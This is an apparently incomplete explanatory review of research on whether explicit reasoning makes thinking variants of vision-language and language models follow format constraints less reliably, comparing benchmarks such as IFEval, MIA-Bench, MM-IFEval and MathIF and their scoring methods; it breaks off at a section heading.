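# Whether Explicit Reasoning Makes Vision-Language Models Follow Instructions Less Reliably

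## What is compared and how adherence is measured

A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts images, and sometimes video, as input. People use these models to describe photographs, read charts and receipts, answer questions about screenshots and solve geometry problems from a diagram. Several model families come in two variants. The thinking variant writes out its reasoning before its final answer, and the instruct variant answers directly. Reasoning tends to help with mathematics and other multi-step problems, but researchers disagree about whether it also helps a model follow the format a user has asked for. Some find that it makes models worse at this, others find that it helps, and a third group finds that it removes some errors and adds others.

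A constraint is an explicit requirement on the output, such as a limit of 50 words, valid JSON, a reply in Spanish or a ban on commas. Adherence is the degree to which the final answer satisfies the constraints in the prompt, whether or not its content is correct. Much of the strongest evidence on reasoning and adherence comes from text-only models and may not carry over to models given an image.

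### From image and prompt to text

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text such as a word or part of one. It generates its output one token at a time, computing each from all the tokens before it. To include an image in that sequence, a vision-language model first converts it into something token-like. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes one way of doing this in a family of open models with both thinking and instruct variants. A vision encoder turns the image into a grid of numerical features. A small network, the merger, then compresses each 2 × 2 block of features into a single visual token, a list of numbers of the same length as those the language model uses for words. The language model continues the combined sequence of visual and text tokens until the answer is complete.

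In a multimodal prompt, the constraint is often a very small part of the input. A grid of 40 × 40 features becomes 400 visual tokens, while "at most ten words and no commas" takes up perhaps a dozen tokens.

A reasoning trace is ordinary text that the model writes before its answer, and the answer's tokens depend on it just as they depend on the prompt. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines the trace as the tokens between the special markers that open and close the model's thought process, and counts everything after the closing marker as the main response. Scorers normally delete the trace before they check anything; otherwise, a 300-word trace would make any answer fail a 50-word limit. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026), a text-only study of the Qwen3 models, removes the thinking block and passes only the final answer to the checking program.

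### Three comparisons that go by one name

"With reasoning" and "without reasoning" can refer to quite different experiments. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a text-only study, distinguishes three settings that are easily confused: a model with its thinking mode on, the same model with the mode off, and the model with the mode off plus the instruction "Think step by step."

That last setting, the prompting comparison, is the oldest of the designs. The experimenter gives one model the same task twice and adds a request for step-by-step reasoning to one prompt. The reasoning then appears unmarked in the answer, so a program that counts words will count it too, unless the experimenter has also asked for tags around the final answer. The two prompts also differ in wording, which can itself change how a model responds.

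A thinking toggle avoids the change of wording. This setting turns reasoning on or off in a single model without changing its weights, the numbers fixed by training. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes one for the Qwen team's text-only models. After training a model to reason, the team trained it further on examples with and without reasoning, so that one model could do both. Users can switch modes by typing /think or /no_think, and developers can set a parameter. With thinking off, the software opens the model's turn with an empty thinking block, which the model has been trained to follow with a direct answer. According to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), the smaller Qwen3 models acquired both modes by learning from the outputs of the larger ones.

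Users can also set a limit on the length of the reasoning. When a trace reaches that limit, the software cuts it off and inserts a sentence telling the model to answer now, and the model answers from whatever reasoning it has so far. This ability came from mixing the two modes, without explicit training by the Qwen team.

The remaining design compares separately trained variants, such as those of Qwen3-VL. Its two variants share an architecture and initial training, but the team then fine-tuned the non-thinking models on answers in a standard format and the thinking models on examples with long chains of reasoning. A difference between their scores may therefore come from the reasoning or from the training, whereas switching reasoning on and off in a single model keeps the weights constant.

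Developers have alternated between offering one model with a thinking toggle and releasing separate Instruct and Thinking models. In July 2025 Qwen announced for its text-only line that "Instruct-only and Thinking-only models are coming back". The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507*, called this a reversal of the approach from April. Newer multimodal releases have the toggle again. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *S1Arena-MM*, tested 21 open multimodal models, counting compressed copies separately, and 13 of them had a thinking mode. They ran one of these, Qwen3.8-27B, with thinking both off and on. They also tested the separate Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-Omni, which also takes audio. Even that separation is not entirely strict, because they could suppress the Thinking model's trace by ending its prompt with an empty thinking block.

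All these comparisons share a weakness: a model may still reason in its visible answer when its thinking mode is off. Lei and colleagues used a judge model to look for explicit steps of inference in the visible text before the final answer. With thinking mode disabled, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a text model with 284 billion parameters, still wrote such steps in 99.9% of its answers to open-ended questions. Across models, these steps were least common on yes-or-no questions and most common on open-ended ones. The tasks were all question answering, and a request for a poem or a caption may well elicit less visible reasoning. When a model does reason in its answer, that text counts against the word limit, while the scorer deletes the trace produced in thinking mode. This can make thinking mode look better at following instructions than it is.

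### A right answer in the wrong form

Suppose a photograph shows a market stall's price board, with apples at three euros a kilo, pears at four and plums at five. The prompt is "Which fruit costs the most?", with three constraints attached. The answer must have at most ten words, use only lowercase letters and contain no commas.

One model answers, "Plums, at five euros a kilo." This is correct and, at six words, within the length limit, but it begins with a capital letter and contains a comma, so it meets only one of the three constraints. Another model answers, "pears are the dearest fruit on the board". The model misread the prices, so this answer is wrong, but it meets all three constraints and therefore scores higher on adherence.

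A user may care about either. A program that parses the reply might crash if the plums are included, while a shopper would rather see them. Only the three constraints count when measuring whether reasoning makes models follow instructions less reliably.

Benchmarks often mix instruction adherence with visual ability. Xiao, Ni and colleagues (2026) point out in *MM-IFEval-Pro* that general tests of visual ability contain unstated format requirements. If a test expects the corners of a box as four numbers in square brackets and a model gives the right numbers in another layout, the scoring software fails to extract them and counts a formatting error as a visual one. Conversely, when an adherence test's constraints concern the content of the picture, a model that misreads the picture can be marked as failing to follow instructions.

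### Three benchmarks

Xiao and colleagues describe MM-IFEval and MIA-Bench as among the most widely used multimodal tests of instruction following, and IFEval as a widely used text-only test. Zhou, Lu and colleagues introduced IFEval in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023), Qian, Ye and colleagues introduced MIA-Bench in *MIA-Bench* (2024), and Ding, Wu and colleagues introduced MM-IFEval in *MM-IFEngine* (2025).

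| Benchmark | Built by | Input | Prompts | Kinds of constraint | Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Zhou and colleagues | Text only | 541 | 25 | Program |
| MIA-Bench | Qian and colleagues | Image and text | 400 | 8 | GPT-4o |
| MM-IFEval | Ding and colleagues | Image and text | 400 | 32 | Program for some kinds, judge model for others |

IFEval contains only constraints that a short program can check. They include numbers of words, sentences and paragraphs, required and forbidden keywords, JSON output, all capitals, a title in double angle brackets, a fixed closing phrase and the absence of commas. Zhou and colleagues added one to three of these to each basic request, removed illogical combinations, reworded the rest for variety and checked the results by hand. Rerunning the program on the same answers gives the same score, but the program doesn't check whether the content is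 correct. For example, one prompt is a question about who built the first artificial ice rink, with a limit of fewer than 487 words, and an answer within that limit would pass even if it named the wrong person.

MIA-Bench uses layered instructions, and a judge model, GPT-4o, awards points for each layer up to a total of ten. In one example, the model has to imagine being the dog in a photograph and list two objects visible without moving its head, in bullet points, within 20 words. The dog's viewpoint is worth four points and each of the other parts is worth two. GPT-4o, which was also one of the models tested, scored eight because it listed a guitar and a car, but the car was behind the dog's line of sight. InternVL-Chat-V1.5 got the viewpoint right but named three objects, and XComposer2 left out the bullet points. Both also scored eight.

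Those three scores of eight reflect different errors, one of perception, one of counting and one of format, but the total doesn't show which is which. Qian and colleagues also give the descriptive part of an instruction the largest weight, four points or six, so a model loses little for breaking a length limit. Ding and colleagues also object that a judge like GPT-4o is unreliable on exact requirements such as word counts, and that nearly all models already scored above 80% on the multimodal tests then available.

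Their own benchmark, MM-IFEval, separates the components better. Of its 400 questions, 300 are "compose-level", with constraints on the written response. In one of these, the model has to explain a dog's behaviour in a photograph in exactly three paragraphs, in the second person, with the word "sorry" at least twice and five other requirements. The other 100 are "perception-level" questions with a known right answer. In one of these, the model sees a poster and has to list the letters that remain visible when its right half is covered, in order and separated by commas. This is close to a visual constraint, one that a model can meet, or a scorer can check, only by looking at the image.

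The compose-level questions have the opposite limitation, as in the dog question above, where none of the requirements depends on the dog. *Empowering Reliable Visual-Centric Instruction Following in MLLMs* (2026) gives an MM-IFEval example in which a model fully satisfies the textual constraint without receiving the image. A compose-level score therefore mostly measures whether a model follows text instructions when a picture is present. This is still a multimodal result, since the picture may distract the model, but it is not evidence that the model can follow instructions about what the picture shows. The perception-level score depends heavily on whether the model reads the image correctly. GPT-4o scored 71.5% on the compose-level questions and 44.0% on the perception-level ones. Its overall score of 64.6% is closer to the compose-level score because there are three times as many compose-level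 questions.

According to the supplement to *MM-IFEngine* (2025), MM-IFEval checks ten of its 32 kinds of constraint by program, including word limits, punctuation and forbidden words. A judge model scores the rest, including strict formats such as well-formed XML, although IFEval checks its JSON constraint by program. For tone and role-play, the model under test writes a second answer without the constraint, and the judge compares the two. Ding and colleagues compared the scoring with human verdicts on 162 constraints and found 90.74% agreement, with 15 disagreements. Such errors do not necessarily favour thinking or instruct variants, but they are a reason to be wary of a gap of one or two points between them.

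### Strict accuracy

IFEval results are percentages, calculated in two ways. Prompt-level strict accuracy is the share of prompts for which the answer meets every constraint. Instruction-level strict accuracy is the share of individual constraints met across all prompts.

| Prompt | Constraints | Met by model A | Met by model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price board | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Photo caption | 1 | 1 | 1 |
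| Chart summary | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Letter of complaint | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| **Total met** | **10** | **8** | **8** |

Both models meet eight of the ten constraints, so both have an instruction-level accuracy of 80%. Model A meets every constraint on two of the four prompts, for a prompt-level accuracy of 50%. Model B's two failures are both on the letter of complaint, so its prompt-level accuracy is 75%. A comparison that reports only one of the two measures can miss a difference between models or overstate one.

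The prompt-level figure is also more sensitive. If a model meets each constraint with probability *p*, independently of the others, it satisfies a prompt with *k* constraints with probability *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. At *p* = 0.90, that is 90% for one constraint, 73% for three and 59% for five. If *p* falls by one point to 0.89, the prompt-level score for five constraints falls by more than three points. Constraints in the same prompt can interfere with each other, so independence is a simplification, but the prompt-level figure is still more sensitive without it. In the original IFEval results from 2023, GPT-4 scored 83.57% at the instruction level and 76.89% at the prompt level.

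"Strict" means that the program checks the answer exactly as the model wrote it. Zhou and colleagues also define a loose version, in which the program makes up to eight versions of each answer by removing asterisks used for bold or italic type, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these, and accepts the answer if any version passes. This allows a response to pass if it opens with "Sure, here it is:" and then follows the instructions. It can also allow an answer that is too long to pass if removing a line brings it under the limit, so the loose figure supplements the strict one. MIA-Bench's points out of ten are closer to instruction-level accuracy, because a response gets credit for the parts it got right.

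### The answer and the trace

All of these scores measure whether the final answer follows instructions. Other studies examine whether the reasoning trace itself does. A model can use a forbidden word several times in its trace while working out how to avoid it, and still leave it out of the answer.

Kwon and colleagues built ReasonIF, a text-only benchmark, to measure how well models follow instructions within the reasoning trace. It has 300 items, each pairing a mathematics, science or common-sense question with one instruction about how to reason. The six types of instruction are to reason in a given language, stay under a word limit, end with a set disclaimer, use JSON, write only in capitals, or use no commas. They tested six open reasoning models and left out closed ones because their developers do not release the traces.

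On average, 15.6% of traces complied. Kwon and colleagues report that every model scored below 25%, though their figure for Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 is 25.0%, presumably after rounding. Compliance varied greatly by type of instruction. DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the language requested, but no trace from any of the six models followed the instruction to use JSON or the instruction to write in capitals.

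When the researchers applied the same instructions to the main response, average compliance rose from 15.6% to 57.3%. In this condition, the prompt told the model to write out its reasoning a second time, between tags in the response, and the instruction applied to that passage, so 57.3% is not an ordinary score for final answers. The gap shows that these models control the form of their visible text far better than that of their traces, but it doesn't measure how they would have done with thinking turned off.

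## The case that reasoning weakens adherence

Limits such as "at most 50 words" or "no commas" are easy to understand, but a single extra word or comma breaks them. Most writing tasks tolerate small errors, so a summary that leaves out a minor point may still be good. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and Graf, 2025) found that even the strongest text models of the time struggled with requests such as answering only "yes" or "no", or using a given word at least three times. Most models had also overfitted to the constraints in existing benchmarks and coped poorly with unfamiliar ones.

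The argument that reasoning weakens instruction following starts with how models learn to reason. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem repeatedly while a program checks its final answers. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) says training then reinforces the reasoning paths that led to correct answers. If the reward depends only on whether the final number is right, a stray comma doesn't lower it, so training doesn't encourage the model to use its reasoning to check the form of its answer.

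DeepSeek-R1, a text-only reasoning model, is a partial example. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), its precursor R1-Zero learned from rewards for accuracy and format, where format meant placing the reasoning between the right markers. That is a different skill from following the format a user requests. After R1's own reasoning stage, DeepSeek trained it further on data that included non-reasoning examples, partly to restore its general abilities.

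The contents of the trace may also make the model less likely to follow instructions. Suppose a user wants one sentence on the trend in a sales chart, with no numbers in it. To find the trend, the model reads off the sales for each year, so its trace fills up with the numbers the answer must leave out. When the answer begins, the most recent text is about the chart, and the constraint is much further back. The model may then add a number or an explanation because it has just worked one out. On this view, models rarely fail because they misunderstand the constraint, so reasoning about the task does little to help them follow it and can distract them from the required form.

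### Asking models to think first

*When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reasoning has this effect in text-only tasks. The first version, from May 2025, mentions 15 models in the abstract but counts 14 in its main IFEval result. The version published at the NeurIPS conference mentions more than 20. All figures below come from the first version.

In the main experiment, each model answered the same instructions twice, first directly and then with a prompt to "carefully think step by step about the constraints and conditions" before answering. The second time, it had to label its thinking THINK and its answer ANSWER. This prompt should favour reasoning, since it directs the model's attention to the constraints.

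The researchers used IFEval and ComplexBench, a harder set of 1,150 instructions with more than 5,300 scoring questions. ComplexBench instructions combine requirements, for example by making one step depend on another or asking for different outputs under different conditions. An answer that fails one requirement also fails any that depend on it. Programs score some requirements and a language model scores others. For both benchmarks, the researchers reported the share of constraints met, using the loose version of the check for IFEval.

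With the reasoning prompt, 13 of the 14 models did worse on IFEval, and all 14 did worse on ComplexBench. The exception was Mixtral-8x7B, which gained 3.4 points on IFEval. The table gives the percentages for seven of the models.

| Model | IFEval, direct | IFEval, reasoning | ComplexBench, direct | ComplexBench, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6 | 90.2 | 69.8 | 67.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86.9 | 79.5 | 66.9 | 62.1 |
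| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.6 | 77.3 | 66.8 | 60.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2 | 84.3 | 71.2 | 71.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.2 | 59.0 | 55.8 | 54.9 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 53.0 | 56.4 | 60.4 | 58.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 49.0 | 40.7 | 36.0 | 26.0 |

Reasoning consistently lowers scores, but the size of the drop varies widely. Llama-3-8B lost 16.2 points on IFEval and less than one on ComplexBench. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, two of the strongest models in the study, lost less than a point on IFEval.

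Most of these models had no special training in reasoning, so the experiment mainly shows what happens when an ordinary model has to write out its reasoning. Li and colleagues also compared two reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts, a comparison closer to the choice between a thinking and an instruct variant.

| Pair | IFEval, non-reasoning | IFEval, reasoning | ComplexBench, non-reasoning | ComplexBench, reasoning |
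|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 90.6 | 90.2 | 69.8 | 69.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 85.2 | 83.3 | 71.2 | 71.1 |

The reasoning model scored lower in all four comparisons, but never by more than 1.9 points. On IFEval, a gap of 0.4 points is only a handful of constraints. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons are not fully controlled, because the reasoning models may have had additional training. Their results are good evidence that a reasoning prompt can hurt adherence, but much weaker evidence that built-in thinking seriously hurts it.

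### Where reasoning helped and where it hurt

The researchers read all 541 IFEval samples and more than 1,000 from ComplexBench, looking for cases where reasoning changed whether the model met a constraint. They found two patterns where it helped and two where it hurt, and illustrated each with answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Reasoning often helped with structure, such as producing valid JSON or putting the whole output in quotation marks. In Li and colleagues' example, the prompt asked the model to repeat the request and then give a name for a new fashion company in double angle brackets. The model met both requirements with reasoning but skipped the repetition without it. Li and colleagues say that the reasoning worked as a checklist, but the trace they print never mentions repeating the request. In the trace, the model also settles on the name "Cipher", while its answer proposes "Thread".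 It is therefore hard to attribute the improvement to anything in the trace.

The example of help with exact wording is more convincing. The model had to write a cover letter ending in "Call me at" followed by a telephone number, with nothing after it. Answering directly, it failed because it put a full stop after the number. When it reasoned first, it noted in its trace that the number had to be the very last text in the letter, with no sign-off or signature, and it left out the habitual full stop. Reasoning also helped with requests such as using the letter q six times or writing exactly 15 words in capitals.

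Reasoning hurt adherence to simple mechanical constraints when the model also had content to plan. Models went over word limits, used capitals in lowercase-only tasks or kept writing after a required closing phrase. In one case, the task was to repeat the request and then write a half-page hotel advertisement without commas. The direct answer complied, but the reasoned answer also copied the sentence asking for the repetition, which contained a comma. The reasoning trace had mentioned the ban on commas twice, so the model had clearly detected it. Li and colleagues attribute the error to the model's focus on the advertisement's structure, but an overly literal reading of "repeat the exact entire request" would explain it equally well.

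Reasoning also led models to add helpful material that broke a constraint, such as an English explanation in a reply that had to be in another language, or commentary on an answer that had to consist only of a quotation. Li and colleagues give the example of an Italian haiku about a yacht that had to use the letter n at least four times and contain no commas. The haiku written after reasoning met every requirement, but the checker failed it because, as they note, the reasoning contained commas.

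Li and colleagues say they assessed the model's answer, but in this last example the checker must have read the reasoning trace as well. If that happened on other prompts, part of the measured drop is a scoring error. The error would be largest for constraints such as comma bans and word limits, which ordinary reasoning text easily breaks. It is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because in the hotel advertisement the comma was in the answer itself.

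Li and colleagues also measured how strongly models attended to the constraints while writing the answer, and found that this attention was usually lower after reasoning. Of the several remedies they tested, the most consistent was to use reasoning only on prompts where a trained classifier predicted it would help.

### Models trained to reason

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), another text-only study, reports much larger drops. It compares three instruct models with reasoning models that other developers had trained from them. The comparison uses prompt-level strict accuracy on IFEval and scores on FollowBench, an instruction-following benchmark, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge for FollowBench.

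| Instruct model | Reasoning model trained from it | IFEval, before and after | FollowBench, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 90.38 → 78.74 | 61.82 → 49.26 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | s1-32B | 80.96 → 58.04 | 60.12 → 51.46 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | OlympicCoder-32B | 80.03 → 57.11 | 59.14 → 46.70 |

Two of the three models lost almost 23 points on IFEval, while the gap between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 in the study by Li and colleagues was 1.9 points. The difference is partly due to the measure, because prompt-level accuracy falls faster than the share of constraints met. Training probably matters more. These three models learned to reason by imitating long reasoning traces, without reinforcement learning for reasoning, whereas R1 had further training to restore its general abilities. A model can lose some of its ability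 to follow instructions if its new training data rarely requires it. These drops show that a reasoning model can follow instructions much less reliably than the instruct model it came from, but they don't show that writing the trace caused the loss.

Fu and colleagues were also concerned that IFEval and FollowBench test general writing, while reasoning models specialise in mathematics. A model might do badly only because the task is unfamiliar. They built MathIF, which attaches constraints to mathematics problems. A program can check all 15 kinds of constraint.

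| Category | Constraints |
|---|---|
| Length | At least, around or at most a given number of words |
| Wording | Include given keywords; use a word a given number of times; avoid given words; write only in a given language |
| Format | A set number of bullet points; a minimum number of highlighted passages; a set number of marked sections; all capitals; all lowercase; a limit or target for fully capitalised words; no commas |
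| Beginning and end | Finish with a set phrase; put the whole response in quotation marks; repeat the request before answering |

The benchmark has 420 prompts, with 140 each for one, two and three constraints. The problems range from GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, to AIME, a difficult American competition. Fu and colleagues removed incompatible combinations and checked by hand that no constraint contradicted its problem. Their "hard accuracy" corresponds to prompt-level strict accuracy. "Soft accuracy" gives partial credit, so a response that meets two of three constraints scores 67%.

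Among the 23 models tested, which had between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters, Qwen3-14B did best, with a hard accuracy of only 50.71% and a soft accuracy of 67.06%. Qwen3-32B reached a hard accuracy of 43.81% and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B 41.43%, both below the much smaller Qwen3-4B at 44.05%. The lowest score was 7.62%, for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct.

Adherence was generally worse on harder problems. Qwen3-14B met every constraint on 71.11% of the GSM8K prompts but only 20.00% of the AIME prompts. Kwon and colleagues found that compliance inside reasoning traces also tended to fall as problems became harder. This fits the idea that effort devoted to content leaves less for form. However, MathIF limited each response to 16,384 tokens, and a model that reached that limit on a competition problem would have had no room left for an answer that met the constraints.

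Adding constraints also made models worse at the mathematics, and only two of the 23 improved. Qwen3-14B solved 71.43% of the problems without constraints and 64.29% with them, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B fell from 52.86% to 31.67%. Fu and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between reasoning and obedience.

Their breakdown of the responses is weaker evidence for this. In the four models they examined, responses that were both correct and compliant were rarer than those that were only correct or only compliant, which they interpret as models sacrificing one goal for the other. But low scores alone produce that pattern. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B gave a correct answer on 31.67% of the constrained prompts and met every constraint on 17.14%. If correctness and compliance were unrelated, about 5% of its responses would be both correct and compliant, 26% only correct and 12%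 only compliant.

The overall rankings also do not show that better reasoners follow instructions less well. Qwen3-14B had the highest adherence and was among the best at solving the problems, while the model with the lowest adherence was one of the weakest at mathematics. The main scores lack a comparison with direct answers. A score of 50.71% shows that reasoning models often break constraints on mathematics problems, but the same models might break just as many with thinking turned off.

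### More training and longer traces

Fu and colleagues did, however, run experiments in which they varied the training or the length of the reasoning. They trained each of four Qwen2.5 models on mathematics in several ways. One was supervised fine-tuning on about 18,000 correct reasoning traces from a stronger model, QwQ-32B. Another added reinforcement learning after the fine-tuning, and a third used reinforcement learning alone. They also tried reinforcement learning alone with a small extra reward for using the markers around the trace. The table gives hard accuracy on MathIF.

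| Starting model | Before training | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning alone | Reinforcement learning with format reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.00 | 7.86 | 7.86 | 9.52 | 10.95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.95 | 7.86 | 7.62 | 10.48 | 14.52 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.28 | 7.86 | 7.14 | 8.33 | 7.62 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.76 | 8.09 | 8.57 | 7.85 | 7.86 |

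Adherence fell in 15 of the 16 cases, while mathematics scores nearly always rose. The loss was clearest in Qwen2.5-7B, which satisfied 67 of the 420 prompts before fine-tuning and 33 after, while its average mathematics score rose from 13.59% to 23.10%. Adherence in the other three models was already low before fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 9.76% to 8.57%, a difference of five prompts. The format reward preserved most of Qwen2.5-7B's adherence but did not help the two mathematics models.

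The researchers also sorted the responses of three models by trace length and found that adherence was lower where traces were longer. Harder problems call for more reasoning, so this correlation could reflect difficulty rather than length. To vary length directly, they added the word "Wait" whenever DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was about to stop reasoning, which made it continue. Soft accuracy on the GSM8K problems declined steadily as they increased the number of these extensions from two to eight. Because the problems stayed the same, this is better evidence that length itself weakens adherence, though it comes from one small model that the researchers forced to continue past the point where it would have stopped.

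The same model then received more reinforcement learning with different caps on response length. With a cap of about 1,000 tokens, hard accuracy rose from 17.14% to 19.05%, but the average mathematics score fell from 36.13% to 28.73%. With a cap of about 8,000 tokens, hard accuracy fell to 14.29% and the mathematics score rose to 39.82%. The intermediate caps gave hard accuracies of 16.43% and 16.91%, so the decline was not perfectly smooth.

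Finally, the researchers repeated the constraint at the end of the trace, just before the answer. Qwen3-32B's hard accuracy rose from 43.81% to 59.29%, while the share of problems it solved fell from 70.00% to 63.81%. The gain in hard accuracy is the largest improvement in the study, and it suggests that many failures occur because the model loses track of a constraint it can follow. However, stating any instruction twice may give it more weight, whether or not there is a long trace in between.

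Li and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no correlation between the length of the reasoning and its effect on adherence. They studied mostly short, prompted reasoning on general writing tasks, so both results could be right. Even so, not all the evidence fits a simple rule that more reasoning means less adherence.

Newer models have replaced those in both studies, and more recent text-only results are mixed. Senthil Kumar turned thinking on and off in Qwen3 models and found average drops of only 0.55 to 3.52 percentage points. *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) still reports that reasoning models overlook some constraints and fail to balance others. Its proposed method, which splits an instruction into separate constraints and maps how they relate, reduced violations by 39% compared with standard prompting and by 27.7% compared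 with step-by-step prompting. If both figures cover the same tests, step-by-step prompting must have reduced violations by about 16% compared with standard prompting, the opposite of what Li and colleagues found.

### From language models to vision-language models

Neither Li and colleagues nor Fu and colleagues tested a model with images, and Fu and colleagues leave vision reasoning models for future work. There are still good reasons to expect similar results from vision-language models. They generate text with a language model, their constraints usually arrive as text, and their thinking variants write the same kind of trace before the answer. If a long trace makes a language model break a word limit, there is no obvious reason why adding an image to the prompt would prevent this.

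Adding vision can also weaken adherence by itself. *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) examines models after visual instruction tuning, the stage in which a language model learns to answer questions about images. These models could fail to follow instructions that the original language model had followed. Their adherence depended considerably on whether the tuning examples specified an output format. A vision-language model may therefore follow constraints less reliably even before reasoning training, which could weaken adherence further.

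But the loss from visual tuning affects thinking and instruct variants alike. If tuning lowers both variants' instruction-following scores by ten points, the gap between them is unchanged. To show that reasoning weakens adherence, researchers need to compare the two variants of a vision-language model on the same prompts.

Vision-language models may also be trained differently from the language models in these studies. *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes a multimodal model with thinking and non-thinking modes. Its developers added a round of reinforcement learning aimed partly at following instructions, and adherence improved in both modes, including a gain of 4.35 points on MIA-Bench with thinking on. Rewarding adherence directly may therefore prevent much of the loss that Fu and colleagues found after training on mathematics alone.

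Reasoning can also help a model interpret images, which a text-only test cannot measure. To follow an instruction such as "name only the objects to the left of the lamp", a model must first work out where things are. A reasoning trace may help with that even if it makes a word limit harder to keep. With video, the model must also find the right moment. *VCIFBench* (2026) describes research on multimodal instruction following as less developed than work on text, particularly for video, so there is less evidence on how models handle such constraints.

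## The case that reasoning supports adherence

A model that answers directly cannot revise its reply, so it has to meet every constraint on the first attempt. A reasoning trace gives it room to list the constraints, write a draft, check it and try again, and the user sees only the final version. For example, a line for a market stall's price board might have to be in lowercase, with at most ten words and no commas. If the model drafts "Plums, at five euros a kilo" in its trace, it could notice the capital letter and the comma and answer "plums at five euros a kilo" instead.

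In *Light-IF*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2025) print a trace of this kind from a text-only model they trained to plan and check its answers. The task, translated from Chinese, was to write an article of exactly ten sentences about the sounds of a city at night, with "light" or "lights" as the third word of the fourth sentence. The model planned to open that sentence with "Under the neon lights", counted the words, and found that the third was "neon". It changed the opening to "Under neon lights" and counted again. Qwen3-32B, given the same task, wrote in its trace that it would check the number of sentences and reread the article, but then started writing without having drafted anything. The researchers call this lazy reasoning and consider it the main reason that reasoning models break constraints.

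On this view, a reasoning trace helps if the model uses it to check its work, and a model that has never learned to do this may gain nothing from writing one. That could explain why Li and colleagues found such consistent losses when they told ordinary models to think first.

A separate reasoning trace may also help a model keep its working out of the reply. *Thinking LLMs* (2024), a text-only study from Meta and two American universities, includes a small example. The researchers gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct primary-school maths problems with the instruction "Output only the number answer." The model still wrote out sums such as "16 - 3 - 4 = 9" in its replies. With a separate trace, it could have done the sums there and replied with only the number. A user who wants a bare number, a JSON object or a ten-word caption might therefore do better with a thinking variant.

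### Teaching a model to think before it answers

The study mainly introduced Thought Preference Optimization, an early method for training a model to reason about everyday requests as well as mathematics. The method starts with a model that already follows instructions, here Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model receives a prompt to write its thoughts before its response. One version of the prompt allows thoughts in any form, and the other requires them to include a draft and an evaluation of it.

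For each training instruction, the model writes eight of these outputs. A judge model scores only the responses, with the thoughts removed. Training then pairs the best output with the worst, thoughts included, and makes the model more likely to produce the better one. Thoughts that tend to lead to good responses become more common, even though nobody tells the model what good thinking looks like. The researchers repeated this for up to four rounds, with 5,000 new instructions in each.

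Judge models tend to favour long responses, so the researchers also applied a length penalty. They rescaled each response's score *s* and length *l* to be comparable across the eight responses, then used *s* − *ρl*, usually with *ρ* between 0 and 0.5. Without this penalty, responses from a model trained to answer directly grew by about 15% in one round. The researchers used outputs that failed to separate thoughts from the response as rejected examples, so training also taught the model to keep the two apart.

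The baseline is the same starting model trained in the same way but without thoughts. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a GPT-4 judge compares each response with one from a reference model.

| Model | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 24.9 | 37.6 | 41.1 | 45.2 | 48.4 |
| Thoughts in any form | 17.3 | 32.8 | 43.0 | 47.0 | 50.2 |
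| Thoughts with a draft and evaluation | 16.4 | 31.0 | 44.9 | 52.5 | 50.8 |

Before training, thinking lowered the model's score by about eight points, which is consistent with the losses Li and colleagues measured with a reasoning prompt. After two rounds of training, the thinking versions scored higher than the direct ones, and the best thinking version finished 4.1 points above the best direct version. The thoughts also became shorter over the four rounds, by 61% with the open prompt and 30% with the other, so the improvement did not come from longer thinking.

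But these scores measure overall preference, and a judge may prefer a lively 60-word answer to a dull 50-word one even when the limit was 50. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, used a related method and tested explicit constraints. They trained text-only Llama and Qwen2.5 models to write a long trace, using a reward model to score the response. For each, they also trained a matching model without the trace. During training, the Llama model's traces began to include lists of constraints and repeated revisions.

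On IFBench, Pyatkin and colleagues' benchmark of unfamiliar constraints, the thinking model led in five of the six main pairs, by 1.0 to 3.1 points, and trailed by 2.1 in the sixth. If each pair were a coin flip, the thinking model would lead in at least five of the six about one time in nine, so this is only mild evidence. The gains on chat benchmarks were much larger, reaching an average of eight points for one pair.

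The training sometimes lowered adherence by more than thinking raised it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 28.2 on IFBench before Bhaskar and colleagues trained it with rewards for answers that people would like. After training, it scored 17.0 without thinking and 20.1 with it.

### Rewarding the constraints themselves

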